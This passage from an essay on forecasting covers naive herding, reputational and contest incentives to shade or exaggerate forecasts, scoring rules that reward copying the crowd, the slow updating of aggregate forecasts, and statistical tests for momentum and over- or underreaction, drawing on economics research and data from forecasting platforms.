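| 5 | Failure | 30% | 99.9% |

By the fifth person, most of the evidence points to failure, but the forecast probability of success is close to 100%. A finer scale doesn't help in this example, because everyone already reports an exact probability.

Eyster and Rabin ran simulations in which signals varied in strength, and their naive forecasters became certain of the wrong answer about 11% of the time. Rational forecasters in the same setting always converge on the truth eventually, and one who starts from even odds has at most about a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of something false along the way. Naive forecasters always end up certain of one answer or the other. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, found a gap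 in the proof of this result and repaired it without changing the conclusion.

Naive forecasts also drift predictably. A crowd's forecast tends to rise further when it is above 50% and fall further when it is below, because later people count the early evidence again. The forecast has usually gone too far already, unlike that of a crowd slowly catching up with the news, and it keeps moving in the same direction whether or not the truth lies that way.

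People can double count without a long sequence of reports. Suppose three forecasters start at 50% and read the same source, whose evidence favors an event by three to one. The source might be a news report, a prominent person's AI timeline or an answer from an AI model. Each forecaster says 75%. A fourth person who starts at 50% and sees these forecasts should also say 75%, because all three rest on the same evidence. If she treats them as independent findings, she multiplies the odds, gets 27 to 1, and says 96%.

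Now suppose each of the three also has a separate clue that favors the event by three to two. Each multiplies 3 by 1.5, gets odds of 4.5 to 1, and says 82%. Multiplying their odds together gives about 91 to 1, or 99%, but this counts the shared source three times. To count it once, the fourth person has to divide by 3 twice, which gives about 10 to 1, or 91%. Averaging the three forecasts would give 82%, which is too low. Oddly, if the three forecasts stay at 82%, the fourth person's forecast should be lower the stronger the shared source was, because less of the three forecasters' confidence came from their own evidence. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) argue more generally that rational people should imitate only to a limited extent, and should often move away from some earlier choices, because imitation makes a group's behavior highly redundant as evidence. They think it unrealistic to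 expect people to correct for this fully.

How much this matters on a forecasting platform depends on what people see. Eyster and Rabin note that if each person sees only the report just before their own, naive people do as well as rational ones, because they add their own evidence once to a number that already reflects all the earlier evidence. So a single displayed median is less of a problem than a median shown with articles, comments and individual forecasts that all rely on the same evidence. The problem also depends on people combining numbers as the model assumes. In the advice-taking experiments, people most often compromised, and a compromise can't be more extreme than both of the original numbers. But those experiments often asked for quantities such as dates, for which compromising is sensible, so their results may not apply to probabilities.

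The direct evidence for naive herding is mixed. Eyster and Rabin cite Kübler and Weizsäcker's finding that more subjects in a cascade experiment behaved like naive forecasters than like any other type. They also cite a related finding that longer cascades are more stable, whereas length would make no difference if people were rational. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) compares groups whose members could see more or fewer of the earlier choices, and attributes the difference in accuracy to naive herding. But its subjects went against their own signals only 36.8% as often as the naive model predicts, so even if they were double counting, most gave their own evidence much more weight than the model allows.

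## Incentives to stay close to the crowd, or to leave it

Everyone in a cascade model wants only to be right. Real forecasters may also want to keep a job, climb a leaderboard or win a prize. Depending on the goal, this can give them a reason to report a number closer to the crowd's than their honest forecast, or further from it.

### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own substantive information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Employers later judge them by both decisions and by how the investment turned out. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding* that the key assumption is that smart managers see parts of the same truth while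 dumb ones see unrelated noise. Smart managers therefore tend to make the same mistake when something unpredictable happens, so employers are less likely to think a manager is dumb if the other manager made the same mistake.

Take an extreme case. Half of all managers are smart, and they all get the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. Each dumb manager gets a coin toss. Ann decides first and Ben second. If employers assume that both follow their own signals, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that Ben is smart:

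| | Ben is right | Ben is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He agreed with Ann | 65% | 46% |
| He disagreed with Ann | 53% | 13% |

Suppose that success and failure are equally likely at the start, Ann invests, and Ben gets a signal against investing. The two signals cancel, so Ben still thinks the odds are even. He can expect employers to put his chance of being smart at about 33% on average if he follows his own signal and about 56% if he copies Ann, so he copies her. Anyone who realizes that he would have copied her whatever his signal was learns nothing from his choice about either him or the investment.

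Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required correlated errors. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that this holds only in a special case. Suppose the managers' signals are independent but the investment starts with a 60% chance of success. Ann's good signal and Ben's bad one cancel, leaving the chance at 60%. Ben wants to look as if his signal was right, and the investment is more likely to succeed than fail, so he invests whatever his signal was. This is nearly the same as an information cascade, except that Ben is protecting his reputation. His choice harms his employer if the investment needs more than a 60% chance of success to be worth making.

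### Looking well informed, and winning

Most forecasters report a number rather than choose between two actions. In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen compare two goals a forecaster might have: convincing clients that she is well informed, and winning a contest.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and an economist's private analysis points to 4%. If both figures have a typical error of one point, her honest forecast is 3%. Her clients know about the 2%, so if they assume her 3% is honest, they will infer that her analysis said 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects her analysis to look a point too high. If she says 2.5%, her clients will infer that her analysis said 3%, which matches the growth she expects. Shading her forecast toward the consensus makes her look better informed, even though 2.5% is a worse forecast than 3%.

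Shading toward the consensus works only while clients are naive. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that once clients expect shading, forecasts become imprecise but are no longer shaded. The forecaster can credibly tell clients that her evidence points above 2%, but not how far above. In this model, concern for reputation therefore always destroys information, but it leaves forecasts too close to the consensus only if people misread them. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but also saw behavior that the standard theory doesn't predict.

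A contest rewards the opposite distortion. If the most accurate forecasters share a prize, then in a very large contest the expected prize for saying $f$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{probability that the outcome is } f}{\text{share of rivals who say } f \text{ when the outcome is } f}.$$

The economist's chance of being right is highest at 3%, and near that peak a small move costs her almost nothing. But her rivals all give some weight to the shared 2%, so a move away from 2% leaves fewer people to split the prize with. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, derive how far she should go. Let $\nu$ be the precision of the shared expectation and $\tau$ the precision of her own evidence. In a pure contest the weight on her own evidence is

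$$\alpha = \frac{\sqrt{\tau(4\nu+\tau)}-\tau}{2\nu},$$

which is about 0.62 when the two are equally precise, whereas an honest forecaster would use 0.5. She therefore says 3.24%. Marinovic and colleagues also combine the two goals, and find that forecasters shade or exaggerate depending on which goal is stronger. They report honestly only if the two happen to balance exactly.

Exaggeration makes each forecast less accurate, but it can improve the average. Every honest forecast includes the same 2%, so the average of thousands of them gives it far too much weight. If growth turns out to be 4%, the average will be 3% for many honest forecasts, 3.24% for contest forecasts, and 2.5% for forecasts shaded for naive clients. Something similar may happen on Estimize, a site for forecasting company earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that seeing other forecasts there makes individuals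 more accurate and the consensus less accurate.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knows the true distributions competes against 30 others. Reporting honestly puts her in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting her answer to one question raises this to 16.2%, and distorting two raises it to 17.3%. These are the best of the distortions they tried, so the gains may be slightly overstated. The incentive to distort is much weaker with ten or more questions, because luck matters less.

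### When copying earns points

Sempere and Lawsen also prove that, under one common kind of score, someone who knows nothing about a question does better by copying the average forecast than by skipping the question. The Brier score of a forecast $p$ is $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The relative Brier score subtracts the average score of the other forecasters:

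$$\text{RBS}(p) = (p-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y)^2.$$

Lower is better, and skipping the question counts as zero.

Suppose three people have said 10%, 30% and 50%, and a newcomer copies their mean of 30%. If the event happens, she scores 0.49, while the others score 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25, for an average of about 0.517. If it doesn't happen, she scores 0.09 and the others average about 0.117. She beats them by about 0.027 either way. This is no coincidence, because

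$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y)^2 = (\bar p-y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2,$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean forecast. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, and it is what the copier gains. She never loses, and she gains most on the questions where people disagree most.

The guarantee is fairly fragile, though. It applies to the mean, and platforms often display a median. If the forecasts are 10%, 10% and 70%, someone who copies the median of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 if the event happens, which is worse than the three forecasters' average of 0.57. The guarantee also disappears if the platform compares people with the Brier score of the aggregate, since a copier's relative score is then exactly zero. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to have average relative scores below −0.05, so if the platform averages scores instead of adding them up,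 a string of copied answers at −0.027 would make a good forecaster's result worse.

If the newcomer believes 20%, she can expect a better relative score from saying so (−0.037) than from copying (−0.027; lower is better). But copying gets her nearly three quarters of the reward without any research.

Sempere and Lawsen also claim that copying makes community predictions "sticky", because new forecasts are averaged with many old copies, and people lazy enough to copy the average rarely come back to update. The argument is plausible, but they didn't measure how many forecasts are copies or how often copiers return. The effect also depends on how the platform combines forecasts. A simple mean would keep counting the old copies in full, but Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a fairly small group who have seen the news can outweigh them. Copiers who do come back could be a bigger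 problem on Metaculus, since a fresh copy of an old number gets as much weight as fresh analysis.

Metaculus has since introduced new scores, including a Baseline score that compares a forecast with chance. On a yes-or-no question, the score is $100(1+\log_2 p)$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who copies a crowd at 30% loses 74 points if the event happens and gains 49 if it doesn't. If 30% is the true probability, the copier gains about 12 points on average. In 2023 a user asked whether this meant that people could collect endless points by copying. Metaculus agreed that someone who always copied the community prediction would get a high Baseline score, because the community prediction is generally a great forecast. It said that hiding the community prediction at first reduces the problem somewhat, and that it would watch what users did and act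 if copying became an issue. It mentioned the idea of an accuracy measure that leaves out forecasts on or near the community prediction.

A forecaster's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened and the logarithms of the other forecasters' probabilities. The score still rewards copying. When three others forecast 10%, 30% and 50%, someone who copies the 30% gets about 20 points if the event happens and about 3 if it doesn't.

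Relative scores also give forecasters a reason to keep evidence to themselves, because sharing it helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that five of the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast. When forecasters share their numbers without their reasons, it is harder for others to tell whether two people are relying on the same evidence.

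A badly designed scoring rule can produce predictable drift even if nobody can see anyone else's forecast. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, multiplied a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime that their forecast covered. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening at the end of the first two weeks of a year-long question, and no chance after that. If it happens, the question closes and the early forecast counts in full. If it doesn't, those two weeks count for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74%. If everyone did this, the aggregate would start far too high and then fall.

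### What financial analysts do

Financial analysts are good subjects for testing these theories because they publish earnings forecasts under their own names, can see each other's numbers, and soon learn the outcome. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus than experienced ones, and are more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, also found that analysts are more likely to be bold if they have more experience, a better record or a larger employer. But analysts with better evidence should stray further from the consensus anyway, so the difference in boldness doesn't show that the others are deliberately moving their forecasts toward it. The finding about jobs is better evidence that analysts have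 an incentive to do so.

Changing employers may have a similar effect. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding after analysts change jobs, but no significant effect on their accuracy overall.

Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, compared analysts' errors with their disagreement, using forecasts from 1987 to 2004 for about 2,800 companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. The typical error of the average forecast was three to ten times the typical spread among analysts, and they estimated it at about 40 times for the full set of US companies. A year ahead, the analysts did no better than someone who assumed that earnings wouldn't change. Guedj and Bouchaud argue that honest analysts with such poor information would have disagreed much more, and that only copying can explain why they didn't.

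Marinovic and colleagues point out that low dispersion and large errors can occur together without herding if private evidence is weak. In their model, with many honest analysts, the ratio of the average forecast's error to the spread is $\sqrt{\nu/\tau}$, where $\nu$ is the precision of what everyone already knows and $\tau$ is the precision of each analyst's private evidence. A ratio of 5 can therefore arise without copying if each analyst's private evidence has five times the typical error of the shared information. An unexpected factory fire would also make every analyst wrong by about the same amount.

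Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test to deal with shared information and common shocks. As Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann explain, it starts from the idea that an honest forecast should be equally likely to turn out too high or too low, whether it is above or below the consensus. If the economist whose honest forecast is 3% shades it to 2.5%, growth will exceed her forecast 76% of the time. If she exaggerates it to 3.24%, growth will fall short of her forecast 63% of the time. The test averages the results for forecasts above and below the consensus. A recession makes more of the high forecasts too high but fewer of the low ones too low, so its effects roughly cancel.

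Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their own information, which is the opposite of herding. Pierdzioch and colleagues found the same in forecasts of housing starts. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that analysts give their private information too much weight, especially when their forecast is more favorable than the consensus. Contests are one possible reason, but optimistic forecasts can also win an analyst's employer more investment banking business, and analysts may simply be overconfident, like the people in Yaniv's experiments who gave advice too little weight.

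Both sets of results can be right because the studies measure different things. Guedj and Bouchaud compare analysts' disagreement with their errors, while Bernhardt and colleagues check whether analysts who disagree with the consensus move too far from it. Suppose analysts all read the same company reports, and each adds a little private evidence and moderately exaggerates it. Their forecasts will still be close together, and will all be wrong when the reports are misleading, but those above the consensus will tend to be too high. It is also possible that young analysts herd even though analysts on average exaggerate.

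I think the overshooting results are better evidence than the low dispersion of how analysts use private information, but they don't settle what incentives analysts have. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests those incentives using mergers between brokerages, which change the number of analysts forecasting a company's earnings. In the theory behind the test, adding forecasters makes forecasts less dispersed if analysts want to stay near each other, and more dispersed if they want to stand out. The results point strongly to an incentive to herd. But a merger can also change which analysts remain, which could affect how much they disagree even if their incentives stay the same.

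## How a slow aggregate produces predictable revisions

A published number responds more slowly to news when forecasters stay close to it, whether they do so because they have anchored on it or because their employers reward them for staying close. A simple model shows how much more slowly it responds and how predictable the number's next move becomes.

### Moving part of the way each period

Let $F_t$ be the aggregate that everyone can see in period $t$, which here is the plain mean of everyone's latest forecasts. Let $x_t$ be the value that the evidence supports at that time. In each period a random share $\lambda$ of the forecasters revise. They look at the evidence and at the last published aggregate, and report

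$$aF_{t-1} + (1-a)x_t.$$

The others leave their old forecasts in place. Since the people who revise are a random sample, the forecasts of those who don't still average $F_{t-1}$. The new mean is therefore

$$F_t = (1-\lambda)F_{t-1} + \lambda\left[aF_{t-1} + (1-a)x_t\right],$$

which simplifies to

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + k\,(x_t - F_{t-1}), \qquad k = \lambda(1-a).$$

So the aggregate closes a fraction $k$ of the gap each period. Because $x_t$ already includes all the evidence behind the old aggregate, any weight on the old aggregate is anchoring in this model.

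Suppose the aggregate stands at 10%, news arrives that warrants 30%, and a quarter of the forecasters revise in each period:

| Periods after the news | No anchoring ($a = 0$) | Anchoring ($a = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 13% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 19.6% |

After four periods, the aggregate is still more than six points too low without anchoring and more than ten points too low with it. But the numbers in the right-hand column don't show that anyone anchored. If only 15% of forecasters revised in each period and none of them looked at the aggregate, $k$ would also be 0.15 and the path would be identical.

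Individual forecasts can show whether the people who revise are anchoring, but a chart of the aggregate can't. Just after the news, those people will say 30% if they aren't anchoring and 22% if they are.

### How well one revision predicts the next

Each revision closes a fraction $k$ of the gap and leaves $1-k$ of it. If $x_t$ is a martingale, new evidence won't widen or narrow the remaining gap on average, so

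$$\mathbb{E}[F_{t+1} - F_t] = k(1-k)(x_t - F_{t-1}) = (1-k)(F_t - F_{t-1}).$$

The expected next revision is $1-k$ times the last one. In the example without anchoring, after a rise of 5 points we should expect a further rise of 3.75 points. With anchoring, after a rise of 3 points we should expect a further rise of 2.55. The slower aggregate moves less each time, but each move is a better predictor of the next.

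This result depends on a random share of people revising each time. If the same quarter of the crowd revises in every period because everyone else has lost interest, and there is no anchoring, the mean rises from 10% to 15% and stays there. It then has no momentum, although it is still 15 points too low. A median can behave differently from a mean. If a random quarter revises each period, and everyone starts at 10% and moves to 30% when they revise, the median stays at 10% for two periods and jumps to 30% in the third, when more than half have revised.

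### Why the drift usually stops

In the model, the expected revisions shrink over time and add up to the remaining gap. With $k$ at 0.25, less than 6% of the original gap remains after ten periods. From then on, the aggregate is about as likely to be too high as too low, and its direction depends on new events. So slow updating can explain a few weeks of drift after a piece of news, but it can't by itself explain why a forecast falls for years.

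A long drift requires news that keeps moving the evidence-based value in the same direction. If that value falls by one point every period, the aggregate eventually falls at the same rate but stays $(1-k)/k$ points too high. This gap is 3 points when $k$ is 0.25 and 5.7 points when $k$ is 0.15.

Something like this seems to have happened with interest rates. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that average forecasts of interest rates were systematically too high in two surveys of American professional forecasters, with data running from as early as 1981 to 2016. They think this is probably because rates fell over most of the period and forecasters adjusted only partially to the trend. The errors are weaker evidence of a mistake than they look, because the long fall in rates happened only once. A forecaster could have given sensible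 weight to a rise that didn't come, as with the ten-sided die that never shows a 0.

### Testing for slowness without knowing what the news warranted

Nobody records $x_t$, but outcomes can stand in for it. If $x_t$ makes correct use of the evidence, the outcome $y$ will equal it on average. The expected error of the aggregate is then the gap that remains after the latest revision:

$$\mathbb{E}[y - F_t] = x_t - F_t = \frac{1-k}{k}\,(F_t - F_{t-1}).$$

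A researcher can therefore regress the error on the latest revision across many forecasts. The slope should be zero if the aggregate responds fully at once, and 3 if $k$ is 0.25, as in the example, where the aggregate has risen by 5 points after one period and still has 15 to go. Solving for $k$ gives $k = 1/(1+\text{slope})$.

In the final version of their study, published in 2015, Coibion and Gorodnichenko run this regression on professional forecasts of US inflation over the coming year and estimate a slope of about 1.2. Under the model, this slope implies that the average forecast closes about 45% of the gap each quarter. After a surprise that should raise expected inflation by one point, the average forecast would still be about 0.3 points too low six months later.

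Earlier studies looked for momentum in the revisions themselves, using successive forecasts of the same event, such as economic growth in a particular year. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls such forecasts weakly efficient if past revisions don't help predict later revisions or errors. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions. The tests probably weren't independent, since forecasters faced the same shocks in the same years, but so many positive correlations are hard to explain by chance.

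Slow revisions can make forecasts less useful when people need them most. Loungani and Rodriguez (2008), in *Economic Forecasts*, examined private-sector growth forecasts for 14 major economies from 1990 onward and found that the revisions were extremely smooth, so forecasters didn't call a recession until fairly late in the year it occurred. Forecasters were also slow to take in news from outside their own economies.

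None of these results shows that forecasters were copying each other. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* comes closest. It uses about 1,200 revisions between 1978 and 1982 by four major forecasters and their consensus, and suggests that forecasters avoid large, rapid changes and may move toward a consensus. But a reluctance to make large changes would produce momentum even if each forecaster worked alone.

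Outdated forecasts are probably not the main reason the average moves slowly in these surveys. Bordalo and colleagues report that only a small share of the professionals fail to revise meaningfully in a given quarter. If nearly everyone revises, then $\lambda$ is close to 1, and a $k$ of 0.45 must come mostly from people moving only part of the way. That could be anchoring, but it could also be sensible, because someone who gets a noisy private signal should move only part of the way toward it. Averaging many forecasts cancels most of the noise but not the partial adjustment, so the average moves only part of the way toward the truth.

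### A slow average of sensible forecasts

The economist from the contest example can show how this works. Her honest forecast of 3% gave equal weight to a shared expectation of 2% and her own analysis, which pointed to 4%. Suppose nine economists are in this position, with independent errors, and their private analyses average 4%. Their honest forecasts average 3%. But together they have nine private analyses and one shared expectation, all equally precise, so the best estimate from all of this evidence is

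$$\frac{2 + 9 \times 4}{10} = 3.8\%.$$

The shared expectation has half the weight in the average forecast when it should have a tenth, even though each economist was right to give it half.

Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, prove that this happens with the mean of analysts' earnings forecasts, and propose a correction. Take the mean forecast and add a positive multiple of its latest change. In the example, the mean has risen by one point from 2%, and adding 0.8 times that rise gives 3.8%. More generally, with $n$ forecasters, shared information of precision $\nu$ and private analyses that each have precision $\tau$, the right multiple here is

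$$\frac{(n-1)\nu}{\nu + n\tau}.$$

This is the slope from regressing the errors on the revisions, and it is positive whenever there are at least two forecasters and some shared information. So the slope can be positive even if everyone revises, nobody sees anyone else's forecast and nobody makes a mistake.

Crowe (2010), in *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, finds this pattern in growth forecasts for a panel of countries. The average forecast gives too much weight to older public information, and Crowe concludes that individual irrationality isn't the cause. The forecasters seem unaware of the problem. A simple adjustment reduces forecast errors, but by only 5%.

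Predictable errors don't always lead to predictable revisions. If the nine economists learn nothing more, their average stays at 3% until the growth figures come out. But if someone publishes that average, an economist who understands how it was formed can work out that the nine analyses average 4%, and she moves to 3.8%. If the others do the same, the average, which had already risen by one point, rises by another 0.8 points. Publishing the average has created momentum, and it has also made the average much more accurate. To call the momentum harmful, we would have to show that people revised more slowly than they could have, given what they knew.

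### When individuals overreact and the average underreacts

A consensus can respond too slowly even when its individual members overreact. Bordalo and colleagues found this pattern by running the error-on-revision regression separately on individual forecasts and on their average. They used 22 series from the two surveys, covering variables such as growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. When the average forecast was revised upward, the outcome was generally higher still, which means the consensus had underreacted. Individuals usually overreacted: after they raised their forecasts, outcomes tended to come in below the new numbers.

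Individual forecasters can overreact even while their average underreacts. Suppose each of the nine economists responds to her own analysis 50% more strongly than she should, which is about the average overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues estimate. An economist whose analysis says 4% now forecasts 3.5%, but her own evidence supports only 3%, so she should expect the outcome to be lower than her forecast. The average of the nine forecasts is also 3.5%, but their combined evidence supports 3.8%. The average is too low because each economist gives no weight to the other eight's evidence, even though she overreacts to her own. As with the contest forecasts, the individual mistake brings the average closer to the truth.

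This is a fairly serious problem for using a slow consensus as evidence of anchoring. Someone anchored to an old forecast should move too little, but in most of the individual series forecasters move too much. Bordalo and colleagues did find that individuals underreacted in forecasts of short-term interest rates, and they cite Bouchaud and others, who found the same for analysts' forecasts of earnings a year ahead. The explanation Bordalo and colleagues give also doesn't rule out some pull toward the crowd, since a person could overreact to her own evidence and still give the consensus more weight than it deserves.

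Bordalo and colleagues also mention an argument by Fuhrer that points more directly toward herding. In one of the surveys they used, people whose forecasts were above the consensus tended to revise down, and people below it tended to revise up. But they may have done this because they learned something from the consensus. It would also happen if some forecasts were high or low partly by chance, because the same chance error is unlikely to recur in the next round.

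### How noise hides momentum

Random movements can also make a slow aggregate look like one that overreacts. Suppose a published forecast is one point too high today because a few careless people happened to answer, and the error is gone tomorrow. The forecast rises by one point and then falls by one point. Enough of these reversals can cancel out the momentum in the series.

Let $V$ be the average squared size of the underlying revisions, and suppose each published number also contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The noise in today's number raises today's revision and lowers tomorrow's by the same amount. The correlation between successive revisions is then

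$$\frac{(1-k)V - \sigma^2}{V + 2\sigma^2}.$$

If $k$ is 0.25 and there is no noise, the correlation is 0.75. If the noise is typically half as large as the underlying revisions, the correlation drops to 0.33. If the noise is as large as the revisions, it is about −0.08. A researcher who saw the last figure might conclude that the forecast overreacts slightly, even though it closes only a quarter of the gap each period.

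One remedy is to compare revisions two periods apart. Today's revision and the one two days later share no noise, so noise can weaken their correlation but can't make it negative. In the example where noise and revisions are equally large, that correlation is about 0.19. Another remedy is to use weekly or monthly changes, which contain more news for the same amount of noise. This matters a lot for daily records from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where a quiet question may receive only a handful of new forecasts in a day.

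Researchers can also pool data from many events. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) shows how to do this with Nordhaus' test, which makes the test more powerful when each event has only a few forecasts. It also discusses how to interpret negatively correlated revisions. Pooling reduces random variation in the estimate, but it doesn't remove the reversals that noise adds to every series, so a pooled test of noisy forecasts may find a clear negative correlation and fail to detect the underlying momentum.

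Noise distorts the error-on-revision regression in the same direction. A forecast that is accidentally too high produces both an upward revision and an outcome below the forecast, as overreaction would. Averaging cancels much of this noise, so individual forecasts contain more of it than the consensus does, which could produce the contrast between the two that Bordalo and colleagues found. They checked for measurement error, among other problems, and still concluded that individuals typically overreact. But random changes of mind and overreaction have such similar effects that it isn't obvious how much of each there is.

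### What the movement test can find

The test in which Augenblick and Rabin compare squared movement with the fall in uncertainty is useful here because it needs neither a model of the news nor a choice of how many days to leave between revisions. For a single revision from $p$ to $p'$, the difference between the two is

$$(p'-p)^2 - \left[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\right] = (2p-1)(p-p').$$

A coherent forecaster's $p'$ equals $p$ on average, so the right side averages zero. The average is positive if forecasts tend to move back toward 50% and negative if they tend to move away from it. If $p$ is exactly 50%, the right side is always zero, so the test can't detect any mistake in a revision that starts there.

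In the earlier example, the forecaster says 20% before a report that has a 25% chance of justifying 50% and a 75% chance of justifying 10%. Her initial uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the outcome becomes known after the report, all of that uncertainty disappears, so her total movement should average 0.16.

| What she does with the report | Her next forecast | Average total movement |
|---|---|---|
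| Moves all the way | 50% or 10% | 0.160 |
| Doesn't read it | 20% | 0.160 |
| Moves halfway | 35% or 15% | 0.145 |

The person who moves halfway shows too little movement on average, so enough forecasts like hers would fail the test. The person who never reads the report passes, and Augenblick and Rabin point out that so does anyone who misses some evidence or reports only occasionally, as long as they use what they see correctly. This could be an advantage, because it lets the test distinguish people who update rarely from people who update too little.

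This distinction isn't visible in an aggregate. Suppose half of a crowd reads the report and moves all the way, while the other half doesn't read it. Every individual passes, but the crowd's mean fails because it is 35% or 15%, the same as the forecasts of someone who moves halfway. A failure by the aggregate therefore can't show that anyone has anchored or underreacted.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who made 593,218 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year were more likely to do so in the second half. The organizers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so some of them may have been careless. But Augenblick and Rabin calculate that noise alone could explain the result only if its standard deviation were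 about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which they consider implausible.

This result, like the one for the economists, suggests that sluggish individuals aren't the main problem, at least on average. It fits the finding in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Most daily news about a geopolitical question is probably weak evidence, so the same people could change their forecasts too much in ordinary weeks and still respond too slowly when something important happens.

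A single total could miss this completely. Augenblick and Rabin found that overall movement in their data from the betting market Betfair was close to the overall fall in uncertainty, because overreaction early in the events offset underreaction later.

The test can also mislead if researchers choose their questions badly. Suppose an aggregate is slow to respond to surprising news and is at 10% when the evidence warrants 30%. It will tend to rise toward 50%, which counts as too much movement. If it is at 70% when the evidence warrants 90%, it will tend to move away from 50%, which counts as too little. Underreaction produces too little movement on average across all the news that might arrive, but a researcher who picked only questions with dramatic, unexpected news might find too much movement in a slow forecast.

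Noise has a similar effect because it always adds movement. If a daily forecast contains independent noise with a typical size of two points, the noise adds $2 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0008$ to the average movement each day. Over 100 days this comes to 0.08, which is half the movement we should expect on a question that starts at 20%. That much noise would easily hide the missing 0.015 in the example of the forecaster who moves halfway.

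Augenblick and Rabin show that people's forecasts move too little when they give new evidence too little weight, but also when they strongly exaggerate what they already believe, at least until they learn the outcome. The naive forecasters who repeatedly count early evidence make the second mistake. Their forecasts go further from 50% when they should be returning to it, so they show too little total movement for a while, and then a great deal if the outcome proves them wrong. Including the outcome in the record can therefore change whether their forecasts appear to move too little.

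For a slow aggregate, the correlation between successive revisions is probably the better first test, provided there isn't too much noise. The aggregate closes only part of the gap in each period, so successive revisions reflect the same old news and are correlated. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, the movement test was much better at detecting individual underreaction. With 100 series of forecasts, it detected a mild case 63% of the time, compared with 14% for the simplest correlation test. But unlike a slow aggregate, those simulated forecasters misread each new signal and never went back to correct the error.

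The movement test also needs a fair amount of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 19 resolved questions that start at 20%. The test works so simply for probabilities only because a probability determines how uncertain the forecast is. A forecast of 3% growth could come from someone who is nearly sure or from someone who has no idea, and a revision that is reasonable for the second person might be far too large for the first. Researchers therefore can't apply the test to expected values, such as mean dates for advanced AI, unless the forecasters also report how uncertain they are.

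## Experiments that show or hide other people's answers

The history of an aggregate forecast can show that it responded slowly to news, but not whether forecasters were copying each other. Suppose the forecasters on a question raise their numbers by an average of six points on the day a news story appears. They may all have read the story and made up their own minds, or a few may have read it while the rest followed the median.

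The economist Charles Manski named this the *reflection problem* in 1993. He compared it to watching a person and a mirror image move together and trying to tell which one causes the other to move. Suppose each person's revision is their own response to the news plus a fraction $b$ of the group's average revision, $m$. If the average response to the news is $N$, then

$$m = N + bm, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{N}{1-b}.$$

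If the average forecast rises six points, people could equally have responded strongly to the news without influencing each other ($N = 6$, $b = 0$) or responded half as strongly and influenced each other a lot ($N = 3$, $b = 0.5$). Regressing each person's revision on the group's average revision can't distinguish these cases, because the individual revisions must average to the group's revision, so the slope is always 1.

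Hiding the group's forecasts from a few randomly chosen people solves the problem. They read the same news as everyone else, so their forecasts will still rise by six points on average if there is no influence, but by only three if $b = 0.5$. This shows how far people move toward visible forecasts. To find out whether visibility makes the aggregate worse, researchers also have to compare the outcome with two aggregates, one from people who could see the others' answers and one from people who couldn't.

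### What Estimize users looked at

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Zhi Da and Xing Huang made both comparisons on Estimize, a site for forecasting company earnings. Each company has a page with its past earnings, the site's consensus (a plain average) and everyone's individual forecasts. From the site's logs, they could tell whether a user had spent more than five seconds on that page before forecasting. The data cover 38,115 forecasts by 2,516 people for 2,147 quarterly earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. For the average announcement, users had viewed the page before making about 36% of the forecasts.

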